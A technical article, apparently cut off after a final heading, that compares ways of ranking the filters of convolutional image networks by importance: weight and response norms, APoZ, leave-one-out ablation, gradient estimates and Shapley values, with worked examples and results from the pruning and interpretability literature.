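# Ranking the filters of an image network: weight norm, response norm and leave-one-out compared with Shapley values

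## Filters, removal and the purpose of an importance ranking

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mostly for images, that turns the pixels of a picture into an answer such as "zebra" through a series of layers. Each layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of numbers (weights) that training has adjusted. Large networks have thousands of filters. Inception-v3, a well-known image classifier, has 17,216 before its final layer. An importance ranking orders the filters by how much the network's performance depends on each one. Some methods compute a ranking in seconds and others take a cluster of machines most of a day, so it matters whether the slower methods give a better order.

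### What a filter computes

Take an image five pixels wide and five high, dark on the left and bright on the right, and a filter of three by three weights:

```
image            filter         response
1 1 1 8 8        -1  0  1       0 21 21
1 1 1 8 8        -1  0  1       0 21 21
1 1 1 8 8        -1  0  1       0 21 21
1 1 1 8 8
1 1 1 8 8
```

The network lays the filter over the patch in the top left corner, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, and adds the nine products. Every pixel in that patch is 1, so the left column contributes -3, the right column contributes +3, and the sum is 0. One step to the right, the right column of the patch holds 8s, and the sum is -3 + 24 = 21. Repeating this at every position gives the grid of nine numbers on the right, which is the filter's response to the image. Many papers call this a feature map or activation. This filter gives large numbers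 where brightness rises from left to right. On the mirror image it gives -21 at the edge, and most networks then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns every negative number into zero. Filters usually have a bias, a constant that the network adds to each sum, but here it is zero.

A filter in the next layer works the same way, but its input is all the responses from the layer before. If that layer has 64 filters, a three-by-three filter in the next one has 64 slices of nine weights, 576 in all. It multiplies each slice with the matching response and adds everything into one number per position. The edge filter above supplies one of the 64 responses, and how useful it is depends on the other 63 filters. The patterns grow more complicated over many such layers. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) describes edge-like patterns in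 early layers, textures in the middle and object-like images at the end, along with some filters in the middle that have no pattern a person could put into words. Papers in this field also call a filter a neuron, a unit, a node or a channel.

### What people do with a ranking

One use of an importance ranking is to choose which filters to study. Researchers often try to understand a network by finding what makes a given filter respond strongly, but 17,216 filters are too many to examine this way. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, criticize the common practice of picking filters at random and propose starting with those that contribute most to performance.

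A ranking can also guide repair. If a few filters cause an unwanted behaviour, deleting them is quicker than retraining and needs far less data. Ghorbani and Zou tried this on a network that recognised gender from photographs and made more mistakes on Black women, and on a network that an attacker could fool with tiny changes to the image. In the face experiment they measured accuracy on a balanced set of faces, so the filters to delete were those with the most negative scores. In the other they measured the attacker's success minus the accuracy on clean images, so the filters to delete were those with the highest scores. Only the sign differs, since both repairs need the few filters with the strongest effect on the unwanted behaviour.

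The oldest and most common use of an importance ranking is compression, or pruning, which makes a network smaller and faster. *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2020) describes the usual procedure. Engineers train a large network, rank the filters of one layer (usually starting with the last), delete the lowest-ranked filters, train a little more to recover the lost accuracy, and move on to the layer before. Deleting a filter removes its weights and the matching slice of every filter in the next layer, which directly reduces the number of calculations.

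Studying or repairing a network requires the top of the ranking to be right, while compressing it requires the bottom to be right, so evidence that a score works for one purpose is weak evidence that it works for the other. Suppose that 100 of a network's 1,000 filters matter and the other 900 do nothing. A score that puts the 900 at the bottom but orders the 100 randomly is perfect for compressing the network to a tenth of its filters, but its top ten are an arbitrary ten of the 100 that matter. A score that puts the ten most important filters at the top and orders the other 990 randomly works very well for someone studying ten filters, but an engineer who deletes the lowest 500 will remove about 45 filters that matter.

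### Choices that come before any score

Removing (or ablating) a filter means overwriting its response with a fixed value on every image and leaving all other weights unchanged. A sub-network is a trained network with some of its filters removed. If N is the set of all filters and S is a subset of N, V(S) is the performance of the sub-network that keeps only the filters in S, and V(N) is the performance of the whole network. Ghorbani and Zou do not retrain the network after a removal, because even brief retraining for each S would take too much computation. A better reason not to retrain is that it changes the remaining filters, so the measurement would describe a different network.

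V can be any number computed from a network's answers, and the choice decides what "important" means. Overall accuracy is the share of all images that the network labels correctly, while recall for one class is the share of, say, zebra images that it labels "zebra". ImageNet, the standard collection for these experiments, has 1,000 classes. If a filter serves only zebras and removing it cuts zebra recall from 80% to zero, overall accuracy falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The same filter can therefore rank near the top for zebra recall and much lower for overall accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that most single filters in real networks contribute to a subset of classes and have a comparatively small effect on overall accuracy.

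Loss, the quantity that training minimises, is more sensitive than accuracy because it also changes when the network becomes less confident in an answer that stays correct. It can compare the sub-network's output with either the true labels or the intact network's output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, prefer the comparison with the intact network for explaining how a model reaches its predictions. That comparison is useless for repair, because removing a harmful filter can never register as an improvement when the intact network already agrees perfectly with itself.

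Ghorbani and Zou compute their scores on one half of the ImageNet validation images and test the ranking on the other half, which guards against filters that look important only on a particular sample. For single classes they had 25 images for scoring and 25 for testing. Each image therefore accounts for four percentage points of recall, and smaller effects of a filter can be detected only by averaging over many measurements.

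Ranking methods also differ in which filters they compare. Ancona and colleagues rank filters within each layer, and the user decides what fraction of each layer to keep. Ghorbani and Zou rank all the filters of the network in a single list, which can show that some layers matter more than others and takes into account effects between filters in different layers. A single list needs a score whose values mean the same thing in a layer of 64 filters as in a layer of 512. A drop in V meets this requirement, but it is much less clear that the size of a filter's weights does.

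### What to put in place of a removed response

The obvious replacement for a removed filter's response is zero, and the usual alternative is the filter's mean response over a set of images. The simplest argument for the mean is a filter whose response never changes. Suppose a filter gives 5 everywhere, on every image. A filter in the next layer multiplies this by 2, adds 1 from its other inputs, and has a bias of -8, so its sum is 10 + 1 - 8 = 3. Replacing the 5 with zero makes the sum -7, which the ReLU turns into 0. The first filter then appears important, even though it carried no information about the image. Replacing the 5 with the mean, which is also 5, leaves the sum at 3, so the removal has no effect.

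The constant can even be folded into the next layer's bias (-8 + 2 × 5 = 2), and the filter can then be removed. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) made this point early, and *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) uses it to compress networks by deleting the neurons whose output varies least. So engineers as well as researchers can use mean replacement, though pruning traditionally just deletes the filter, which is equivalent to replacing its output with zero.

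Ghorbani and Zou replace a filter's output with its mean because this stops the flow of information through the filter while leaving the average signal to the next layer unchanged. They nevertheless call this "zeroing out". The variation in the signal still shrinks, and *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation* (2026), a method for repairing image networks after pruning, corrects the average and the variation in separate steps.

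The point in the layer where the replacement is made also matters. Many networks have a batch normalisation step after the filter, which subtracts the filter's usual mean m from its response, divides by the usual spread s, multiplies by a learned number g and adds a learned number b. Replacing the response with its mean before this step gives an output of b, whereas replacing it with zero gives b - gm/s, which need not be zero. *Domino Saliency Metrics* (2022) raises this complication for pruning. Two experiments that both report using "zero" may therefore differ, because one may insert it before normalisation and the other after.

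Some evidence from image networks favors replacing a removed filter's response with zero rather than its mean. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) compared the two replacements by removing more and more filters from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. Zero did significantly less damage than the mean, even though the mean was computed separately for every position in the response. A plausible reason is the distribution of responses after a ReLU. A filter might give 0 on nine images out of ten and 50 on the tenth. Its mean is 5, a value it never produces, so mean replacement feeds a false signal into the next layer on every image, while zero is exactly right on nine of the ten. Zero is the natural "off" state for such filters, which weakens the objection in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026),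 a study of language models, that zero is an arbitrary value to the model.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which replacing a component can do harm. It deletes the information the component carried about the input, which is the effect we want to measure. It can also cause what they call spoofing, where the replacement inserts false information and later layers treat the image as a different image or as something unlike anything in training. Their remedy, optimal ablation, is to use the constant that does the least damage on average. No other replacement that ignores the input can do better, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and cannot do better on average than the best of them. The mean is the best constant if everything after the component is linear and the error measure is squared distance, but real networks are far from linear.

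They tried this on GPT-2 small, a language model, with a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, replacement with the best constant did 33% as much damage as replacement with the mean and 11% as much as replacement with zero. They attribute the rest of the damage to spoofing. These figures come from attention heads and similar components and may not carry over to filters, but they suggest that a removal experiment can easily measure more disturbance than lost information. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes a control for this problem in an image network. It compares each mean replacement with a disturbance of the same size but with the channels shuffled, to see how much of the damage comes from size alone.

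The choice between zero and the mean as a replacement matters more in some networks than in others. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, removed a random half of the attention neurons of a vision transformer, an image network without the convolutional layers described above. Accuracy fell from 80.3% to 48.7% with either replacement. Most such neurons have responses centred on zero, so the two replacements are nearly the same. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports the same pattern across seven language models. In the five whose mean activations were close to zero, the damage under the two replacements correlated at 0.988 or more, but in GPT-2, whose means are often well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. After a ReLU no response is negative, so every filter that responds at all has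 a mean above zero. Convolutional networks are therefore closer to GPT-2, where the choice matters more.

The choice of replacement also seems to matter more when many parts are missing. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared replacements in transformers. When the experiment replaced only the parts that a prediction needed, the results for zero, the mean and a value from another input were within seven points of each other. When it kept only a chosen set of parts and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zero, 5% with the mean and 3% with values from another input. The choice can still matter when parts are removed one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether ranking GPT-2's attention heads by single removals could find backup heads. The ranking scored 0.603 with zero and 0.753 with the mean, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

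The choice of replacement value is separate from the choice of score. Li and Janson point out that one can average over many sub-networks with any replacement value. Comparing a score that uses the mean with one that uses zero would mix up the effects of the two choices.

### Cumulative removal, the usual test

There is no list of the truly important filters to check a ranking against, so researchers usually use cumulative removal instead. They remove the filters one after another in ranked order, without putting any back, and record V after each step. The resulting curve starts at the intact network's performance and ends at chance, when no filters are left. A good ranking makes the curve fall quickly when removal starts from the top of the ranking, and keeps it flat for as long as possible when removal starts from the bottom. Each direction tests one of the two kinds of use, so a paper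 that reports only one direction leaves the other use untested.

Such a curve needs a baseline, since any network fails once enough of it is removed. Random removal orders are the natural choice, and Morcos and colleagues, who used these curves to compare whole networks, averaged over ten of them. The test also depends on every choice described above. A score computed from V with mean replacement has an advantage over one computed without V when the test uses the same V and the same replacement. The test compares four scores: the weight norm (the size of a filter's weights), the response norm (the average size of its response), the leave-one-out score (the drop in V when that filter alone is removed) and the Shapley value (its average effect on V across many sub-networks).

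## Scoring a filter by the size of its weights or of its response

Ranking filters by weight norm or response norm takes the least computation, because neither norm requires measuring the network's performance. The weight norm uses only the stored weights, while the response norm requires passing some images through the network once.

### The formulas

For a filter with n weights, the two versions of the weight norm are

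```
L1 weight norm = |w1| + |w2| + ... + |wn|
L2 weight norm = √(w1² + w2² + ... + wn²)
```

The edge filter from the previous section has three weights of -1, three of 0 and three of 1, so its L1 norm is 6 and its L2 norm is √6, or about 2.45. Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, delete the filters with the smallest L1 norms. Ghorbani and Zou use the L2 norm as a baseline.

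The response norm applies the L2 formula to the grid of numbers that the filter produces, and averages the result over images. If the grid has P positions,

```
response norm = average over images of √(r1² + r2² + ... + rP²)
```

On the image that is dark on the left and bright on the right, the edge filter's response holds three 0s and six 21s, so its norm is √(6 × 441) = 51.4. On the mirror image it holds three 0s and six -21s, so the norm is 51.4 before the ReLU and 0 after it. The average over the two images is therefore 51.4 before the ReLU and 25.7 after it. Squaring the numbers keeps positive and negative responses from cancelling. Without it, the average response before the ReLU would be 14 on one image and -14 on the other, and the filter would score zero even though it responds strongly to both.

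*Network Trimming* (2016) introduced a variant based on the average percentage of zeros (APoZ), the share of positions and images at which a filter's response is zero after the ReLU. This method removes the filters with the highest APoZ first. The edge filter gives three zeros on the first image and nine on its mirror image, so its APoZ is 12/18, or 67%. In VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, *Network Trimming* found 631 filters and neurons with an APoZ above 90%. It proposed removing such units because they add little to the layers that follow.

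The response scores also depend on which images are averaged. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a filter that responds only to zebras has an APoZ of about 99.9% and a tiny response norm, even if zebra recall depends on it entirely. Averaging over zebra images alone solves this problem, but a filter that responds strongly to every image then ranks high for zebras, as it would for any other class. The weight norm uses no images, so it gives the same ranking whether V is overall accuracy, zebra recall or an attacker's success rate. None of these scores can be negative. Ancona and colleagues see this as a defect, because a filter can make the network worse, and an unsigned score cannot rank such filters first for deletion.

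### Small weights, small responses, small effects

Ranking filters by either norm assumes that a small response has little effect on the network's answer. Ranking by the weight norm also assumes that small weights produce small responses. Li and colleagues justify their score on the grounds that filters with smaller weights tend to give weaker responses than the other filters in their layer.

Half of that further assumption can be proved. If the bias is zero, no number in the response can exceed the filter's L2 weight norm multiplied by the L2 norm of the patch beneath it (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Small weights therefore guarantee a small response, at least before any normalisation, but a filter with large weights can also have a small response. The table compares the edge filter with a brightness filter whose nine weights are all 0.5, on the same two images.

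| | Edge filter | Brightness filter |
|---|---|---|
| L1 weight norm | 6 | 4.5 |
| L2 weight norm | 2.45 | 1.5 |
| Response norm before the ReLU | 51.4 | 51.8 |
| Response norm after the ReLU | 25.7 | 51.8 |
| APoZ | 67% | 0% |

The edge filter has larger weights but a smaller response, because its positive and negative weights cancel wherever the image is uniform. The difference would be much greater on photographs with large areas of sky or wall. A filter in a later layer can also have large weights on inputs that are nearly always zero, which raise its norm but add almost nothing to its response.

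On this reasoning, the weight norm should be better for finding filters to delete than filters to study. But even the guarantee for small weights is less useful than it seems, because we can't judge a filter's effect from the size of its response without knowing what the next layer multiplies it by.

### Rescaling a filter without changing the network

Suppose a filter in the next layer multiplies the edge filter's response by 2. At the edge in the image, it receives 21 × 2 = 42. If we multiply the edge filter's weights, and its bias if it has one, by 10, the response at the edge becomes 210, because ReLU(10x) = 10 × ReLU(x). If we also divide the next layer's weight by 10, the next filter still receives 210 × 0.2 = 42. The network's output is the same for every image, but the edge filter's L2 weight norm has risen from 2.45 to 24.5 and its response norm before the ReLU from 51.4 to 514.

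Any positive factor c works in place of 10, so we could move a filter to the top or bottom of its layer's ranking without changing what the network computes. Rescaling does not change a score based on V, because removing the rescaled filter has the same effect as removing the original. This holds whether the replacement is zero or the mean, since the mean is also multiplied by c and the next layer's weight cancels that factor. APoZ does not change either, because a zero multiplied by c is still zero.

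*Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2018) makes a related criticism of methods that penalize the weights of some layers during training, hoping to shrink the unimportant ones. Scaling down the weights in those layers and scaling up the weights in the others can make the penalty arbitrarily small without making any filter less important.

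Training influences the factor c, because most training procedures add a penalty on the squares of all the weights, known as L2 regularisation. In the example, the edge filter's weights and the one weight applied to its response contribute 6c² + 4/c² to this penalty. That is 10 for the original filter and 600.04 for c = 10, so regularised training would strongly counteract the rescaling. The minimum is about 9.8, at c = 0.9, where the incoming and outgoing weights contribute 4.9 each. In general, the penalty is smallest when a filter's incoming and outgoing weights have equal sums of squares. In a network that has reached this balance, a filter with large outgoing weights also has large incoming weights, so the weight norm is a better guide than the rescaling argument suggests. Training without the penalty does not restore the balance.

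With batch normalisation, a small weight norm guarantees a weak signal only when the weights are tiny, because the normalisation amplifies weak filter outputs. If we multiply a filter's weights by 10, the mean m that the normalisation subtracts and the spread s that it divides by also grow by a factor of 10, so the normalised output stays the same without any change to the next layer. Ye and colleagues point out that the weights could in principle shrink almost to nothing without any loss of performance. In practice, the normalisation adds a small constant before dividing, to avoid division by zero, so a filter with weights around one millionth does produce almost no signal. Inception-v3 has batch normalisation after its convolutions, which makes the weight norm a weak method for ranking its filters.

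The response norm has a different problem in such networks. Before normalisation, it depends on m and s, which the next step removes. After normalisation and the learned adjustment (multiply by g, add b), the response has mean b and spread |g|, so its average square is b² + g². The response norm is then close to √(P(b² + g²)) and can be estimated from the stored values of g and b, without any images. The images add information only after the ReLU, because the share of the response that the ReLU cuts off depends on how its values are distributed.

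Ye and colleagues propose g itself as the score because it always multiplies a signal of standard size. This is an improvement, since the scale of the filter's weights no longer affects the score. But g can also be rescaled without changing the network, for example by multiplying one filter's g and b by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights on that filter's output by 10. Ye and colleagues use a version of this rescaling in their own training procedure.

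### Filters from layers of different size

Neither norm can be compared between layers, so neither is suited to ranking all the network's filters in a single list. In the version of VGG-16 that Li and colleagues studied, a response has 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions in the first layer and 2 × 2 = 4 in the last convolutional layer. If values in the two layers are typically the same size, the response norm in the first layer is √(1,024/4) = 16 times as large. Dividing each response norm by the square root of its number of positions corrects for this, but not for differences in scale between the layers.

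The number of weights in a filter varies just as widely. A three-by-three filter has 27 weights in the first layer, where its input is three colour channels, and 4,608 in a late layer, where its input is the responses of 512 filters. In *Rethinking the Pruning Criteria for Convolutional Neural Network*, Huang, Shao and colleagues (2020) calculated how this affects the norms by assuming that a layer's trained weights look roughly like random draws from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average L1 norm of a filter with n weights is then about 0.8σn, and the average L2 norm is about σ√n. If σ were the same in both layers, the late filters would have L1 norms about 171 times as large as the early ones and L2 norms about 13 times as large.

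In practice σ differs between layers too, and the two differences do not cancel. Huang and colleagues found that the norms in the first third of ResNet-56, a 56-layer image network, are much smaller than those in later layers. Ranking the filters of all layers together and deleting the smallest therefore starts with the early layers, and can remove so many of their filters that the network stops working. Raw norms cannot show which layers matter more, and Huang and colleagues recommend either normalising the scores in each layer or guaranteeing each layer a minimum number of filters.

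When all filters are ranked in a single list, even the choice between L1 and L2 norms can reverse the order. For example, a filter with 100 weights of size 0.1 has an L1 norm of 10 and an L2 norm of 1, while a filter with 400 weights of size 0.04 has an L1 norm of 16 and an L2 norm of 0.8. The second filter ranks higher by L1 and the first by L2. Huang and colleagues observed this kind of disagreement in VGG-16, whose layers vary greatly in filter size, and much less of it in ResNet-56.

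### The rest of the network

Ranking filters within one layer avoids the problem of scale but not the more basic problem that a filter's importance depends on how later layers use its response. The constant filter from the previous section, which gives 5 everywhere, carries no information, but on a three-by-three grid its response norm is √(9 × 25) = 15 and its APoZ is 0%, so it looks active and important. The standard deviation of the response, which is zero for this filter, would be a better measure than the norm.

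A filter's response can vary without affecting the network's output. The next layer may multiply it by a weight of zero, as in the small network for max(x1, x2) that Ancona and colleagues use to show that neither the weight norm nor APoZ detects a useless unit. The response may also feed a filter whose sum stays so far below zero that the ReLU outputs zero regardless. Conversely, a weak response can determine the network's output if the next layer gives it a large weight.

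These scores also don't reflect whether a filter has substitutes. If we replace the edge filter, which the next layer multiplies by 2, with 100 identical copies that the next layer multiplies by 0.02 each, the network computes the same function. Each copy has the original's weight norm of 2.45 and the original's response norm, so all 100 share the original's rank. But deleting one copy removes only 1% of the edge signal, while deleting the original would have removed all of it. The scores are also misleading for complementary filters, which are useful only together. If one is deleted, its partner in the same layer keeps its weights, response and rank, although it no longer does anything useful. The response norm depends on the filters of earlier layers, because they supply the input, but not on the other filters of the same layer or on anything after it.

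Li and colleagues take the rest of the network into account in one small way. In their greedy pruning, they compute the norms of the next layer's filters without the weights that applied to the deleted filters' outputs. This gives more accurate networks than including those weights, especially after many deletions.

He, Liu and colleagues (2018) go further in accounting for substitutes in *Filter Pruning via Geometric Median for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Acceleration*. They treat a filter with n weights as a point in n-dimensional space and delete the filters nearest to the layer's geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the filters. They regard these filters as the most replaceable. In practice, they skip computing the median and delete the filters with the smallest total distance to all the others, so a filter's score depends on which other filters are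 in the layer.

The idea has two weaknesses. First, a filter can have a substitute even if it is far from the centre of its layer. Two identical filters with large weights lie far from the centre, so both score as hard to replace. Second, Huang and colleagues calculated that if the weights are spread evenly around zero, the geometric median is also close to zero, so a filter's distance from it is practically its L2 weight norm. In most layers, they found rank correlations above 0.9 (1 means an identical order) between the L1 norm, the L2 norm and two versions of the geometric-median score. In the third convolutional layer of VGG-16, all four criteria picked the same eight filters to delete first.

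This explains why He and colleagues' method improves accuracy so little. When they removed 30% of the filters in each layer of ResNet-20, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.20% to 91.09%. A method that selects filters by L2 norm reached 90.83%, with a variation of 0.31 points between runs, so the difference could easily be chance. *Neural Network Compression Framework for fast model inference* (2020), which describes a software toolkit with both criteria, also reports only slightly better accuracy for the geometric median. The survey *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) summarizes He and colleagues' comparisons as showing similar drops in accuracy across the methods.

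### How well the norms work for pruning

Although the weight norm can fail in many ways, it did surprisingly well in experiments by Li and colleagues. They trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and deleted filters from one layer at a time in three orders: smallest L1 norm first, largest first, and random. Deleting the smallest filters reduced accuracy less than deleting random ones in most layers, and in every layer when they deleted 90% of its filters. Deleting the largest first made accuracy fall quickly. The norm therefore helped identify both the least and the most important filters, at least within a layer.

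The network in this experiment used batch normalisation, so the size of the weights could not have mattered directly. A plausible explanation is that regularisation constantly shrinks all weights, and training does almost nothing to counteract this in a filter that later layers hardly use. Small weights would then indicate that the filter was of little use during training. This evidence depends on the training procedure, so a network trained without regularisation may not show the same pattern.

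Li and colleagues also compared the weight norm with five scores based on the response, computed from all 50,000 training images. The weight norm did better than the average response, the L1 response norm, the L2 response norm and the variance of the L2 response norm. The fifth score, the standard deviation of the response, did at least as well as the weight norm until about 60% of a layer's filters had been removed, then got worse quickly, especially in the first three layers.

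The response norm probably did poorly because Li and colleagues measured the responses before batch normalisation. At that point, a filter's response can have a large constant part, which the normalisation then subtracts. This constant raises the response norm but does not change the standard deviation. A response norm taken after the ReLU might have done better, so the experiment is a fair test only of the version taken before normalisation.

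Their results for whole networks look more impressive but are weaker evidence about the ranking. They removed half the filters in the first layer and in the last six convolutional layers of VGG-16, which cut the calculations by 34%, and retrained the network for 40 epochs (passes through the training images). The error rate was 6.60%, against 6.75% for the original. However, they had first pruned each layer separately and measured the accuracy to find out which layers could spare filters. The layers with 512 filters could lose at least 60% of them with no loss of accuracy, even before retraining. The norm was therefore tested only on picking half the filters in layers that could spare more than half.

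In other layers the norms are too similar to help much in ranking filters. He et al. argue that deleting the smallest filters makes sense only if the norms in a layer vary widely and the smallest are close to zero. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet, they found most norms between 0.8 and 1.0, with a minimum of about 0.8. A filter with 80% of the largest norm is hardly negligible. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-110, trained on CIFAR-10, only one filter had a norm near zero. Li et al. observed that accuracy falls faster when they prune layers whose norms differ little.

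Large filters can be expected to have fairly similar norms, even if their weights are random. If the weights follow a bell curve, as Huang and colleagues assume, the standard deviation of the L2 norm is 1/√(2n) of its average, where n is the number of weights. For a filter with 4,608 weights, that is about 1%. The norms in ResNet-18 vary more than this, so the differences are probably not pure chance, but they are still too small to help much in separating important filters from unimportant ones.

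Huang and colleagues conclude that the L1 norm separates filters better than the L2 norm because they measure spread as the variance divided by the average, which becomes ten times as large if all the weights do. Dividing the standard deviation by the average removes this dependence on scale and, under their own assumption, gives nearly equal values of 0.76/√n for L1 and 0.71/√n for L2. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the two norms differed noticeably in only one layer, where L1 did slightly better.

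Filters with nearly equal scores ought to be interchangeable, and Huang and colleagues tested whether they are. They used VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, because the L2 norms within most of its layers are close together. In each of 20 trials, they removed a random 10% of each layer's filters and retrained the network. The accuracy ranged from 71.41% to 72.65%, compared with 72.99% before pruning. They infer that the score may not capture the filters' real importance. This inference is reasonable but uncertain, because retraining is partly random and would have produced some variation even if they had removed the same filters every time.

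Different types of score also rank filters differently. In some layers, Huang and colleagues found only weak rank correlations between weight norms, response-based scores such as APoZ, and scores based on gradients (the rates at which the loss changes with the responses or weights). As a result, a filter that would be kept under one criterion was among the first to be deleted under another. At least one of the two rankings must be wrong about that filter, and finding out which requires removing filters and measuring V.

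### Comparing weights with Shapley values

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, compared weight size with a score based on removal. Their networks were perceptrons, which have single neurons instead of filters, trained to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST. Each had one hidden layer of between 5 and 200 neurons. The researchers trained every size with no regularisation, with L2, and with L1, which penalises the absolute values of the weights and pushes many of them to zero. They repeated each combination ten times, and all the networks were more than 90% accurate.

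They estimated the Shapley value of every hidden neuron, with accuracy as V and zero as the replacement, and correlated it with the average absolute size of the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. The usual weight norm covers only incoming weights. Their score also includes outgoing weights, which partly meets the objection that the norm leaves out the next layer.

In networks without regularisation, the correlation was close to zero up to about 50 neurons, roughly the number the task required, and rose in larger networks. With regularisation, especially L1, it was high at every size. Dixit and colleagues suggest that weight size is a weak guide in a network with no neurons to spare because every neuron contributes, whereas a larger network has superfluous neurons with smaller weights. Regularisation strengthens this contrast by pushing the superfluous weights towards zero. The rescaling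 argument may also explain part of the difference, because without a penalty nothing prevents a neuron from having large incoming weights and small outgoing ones, or the reverse.

Dixit and colleagues also removed neurons from the 200-neuron networks in order of Shapley value. Removing the 40 highest-ranked neurons reduced the regularised networks to chance accuracy, while the unregularised ones still reached 50%. Removing the 160 lowest-ranked neurons left the regularised networks as accurate as before and made the unregularised ones slightly less accurate. These removals test the Shapley ranking, not the weight ranking, but they show that the regularised networks rely almost entirely on 40 of their neurons.

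This unevenness limits what we can conclude from a high correlation. Suppose that 160 neurons have weights and Shapley values of exactly zero, and that the other 40 have weights and Shapley values drawn independently from the range between 1 and 2. Among those 40, weight size does not predict importance. Yet the correlation across all 200 neurons is about 0.96, because both scores separate the idle neurons from the active ones. The high correlations under L1 regularisation are therefore good evidence that weight size can identify neurons to delete from such a network, but much weaker evidence that it can identify the ten most important ones.

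## Scoring a filter by removing it alone

The leave-one-out score measures importance directly, by removing each filter in turn from the otherwise intact network.

### The score and its cost

For a filter i,

```
leave-one-out score of i = V(N) - V(N without i)
```

A program first measures V for the intact network. It then overwrites the response of one filter, measures V again, restores the filter and moves on to the next. This takes one evaluation for the intact network and one for each filter. VGG-16 has 4,224 filters, so it needs 4,225 evaluations, and Inception-v3 needs 17,217. Removing a filter doesn't change the responses of earlier layers, so the program can store those instead of recomputing them.

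A positive score means the network performs worse without the filter, and a negative score means it performs better. If V is a loss, where lower is better, the order of subtraction is reversed.

### Estimating the score from gradients

The idea is almost as old as training multilayer networks. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky (1988) trained a network to a set level of performance, estimated each unit's relevance, deleted the least relevant units and repeated the cycle. They wanted to improve networks and to understand them. The textbook *Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999) defines this relevance as the error without the unit minus the error with it, which is the leave-one-out score with error as V.

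Mozer and Smolensky estimated the relevance of each unit without removing it. They imagined a gate α that multiplies the unit's output, so that α = 1 leaves the unit alone and α = 0 removes it. If the error changes at a steady rate as the gate closes, its slope at α = 1 is enough to predict the error at α = 0. The method used to compute gradients during training can provide this slope for all units at once.

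The estimate is poor where the error does not change at a steady rate as the gate closes. In the earlier example of a constant filter, a gate turns the next filter's sum of 10 + 1 - 8 = 3 into 10α - 7. This sum reaches zero at α = 0.7, and the ReLU keeps the output at zero for any smaller α. Based on the slope at α = 1, closing the gate should lower the output by 10, but the output falls by only 3.

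Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, applied both versions to filters. They call the ranking by actual single removals the oracle. To approximate it, they multiply each number in a filter's response by the gradient of the loss with respect to that number and add up the products. Apart from a constant factor, this sum is the slope of the loss with respect to the filter's gate. In a well-trained network the slope averages to almost zero over the images, so they take its absolute value for each image before averaging. The score therefore estimates the average size of a filter's effect on the loss, regardless of direction. If removing a filter raises the loss by 0.1 on half the images and lowers it by 0.1 on the other half, its leave-one-out score is zero, but its gradient score can be 0.1.

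They then checked how closely several scores that take little compute match the oracle's ranking within each layer. They used VGG-16 and AlexNet, an older image network, mostly after further training on pictures of birds or flowers. The table gives each score's rank correlation with the oracle, using the absolute value of each change in loss.

| Network and images | Weight norm | Mean response | APoZ | Gradient estimate |
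|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.09 | -0.06 | 0.58 |

Barrett and colleagues cite this paper for the claim that the summed size of a filter's weights is among the best signals of its importance. In the four bird and flower experiments, however, the weight norm had the lowest correlation of all the scores that Molchanov and colleagues tried. It did well only on ImageNet, where the response scores were nearly useless. A plausible reason is that the bird and flower networks got most of their weights from earlier training on ImageNet, so the size of a weight reflects the old task more than the new one.

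The gradient estimate did best or tied for best in these comparisons, but only within layers. When Molchanov and colleagues ranked all the filters of the bird version of VGG-16 in a single list, the estimate's correlation with the oracle was 0.14. The correlation rose to 0.73 after they rescaled each layer's scores to a common size.

### What the score gets right

Scores from actually removing a filter don't need this rescaling, because a drop in V means the same thing in every layer. In the bird network, Molchanov and colleagues found that the typical filter mattered less in deeper layers, but that every layer had filters near both the top and the bottom of the ranking.

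The score also reflects everything later layers do with a response, so with mean replacement it avoids the norms' errors on responses that are constant, unused, or weak but decisive. Unlike the norms, it can be negative, and it depends on the choice of V.

No ranking is better than leave-one-out for choosing a single filter to remove. A filter's score is V(N) minus the value of V without that filter, so removing the filter with the lowest score leaves the network with the highest V. This is guaranteed only for the first filter removed, and only for the images, V and replacement value used in the measurement.

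Single filters may not be the right things to remove, since a network could spread its information over arbitrary mixtures of them. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* compared single filters with random mixtures of filters from the same layer. The single filters were more specialised towards particular classes, and they also mattered slightly more for overall accuracy. Removing single filters is therefore likely to be more informative when V is the recall for one class, which is also where the shortage of images is worst.

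### Too few images to tell filters apart

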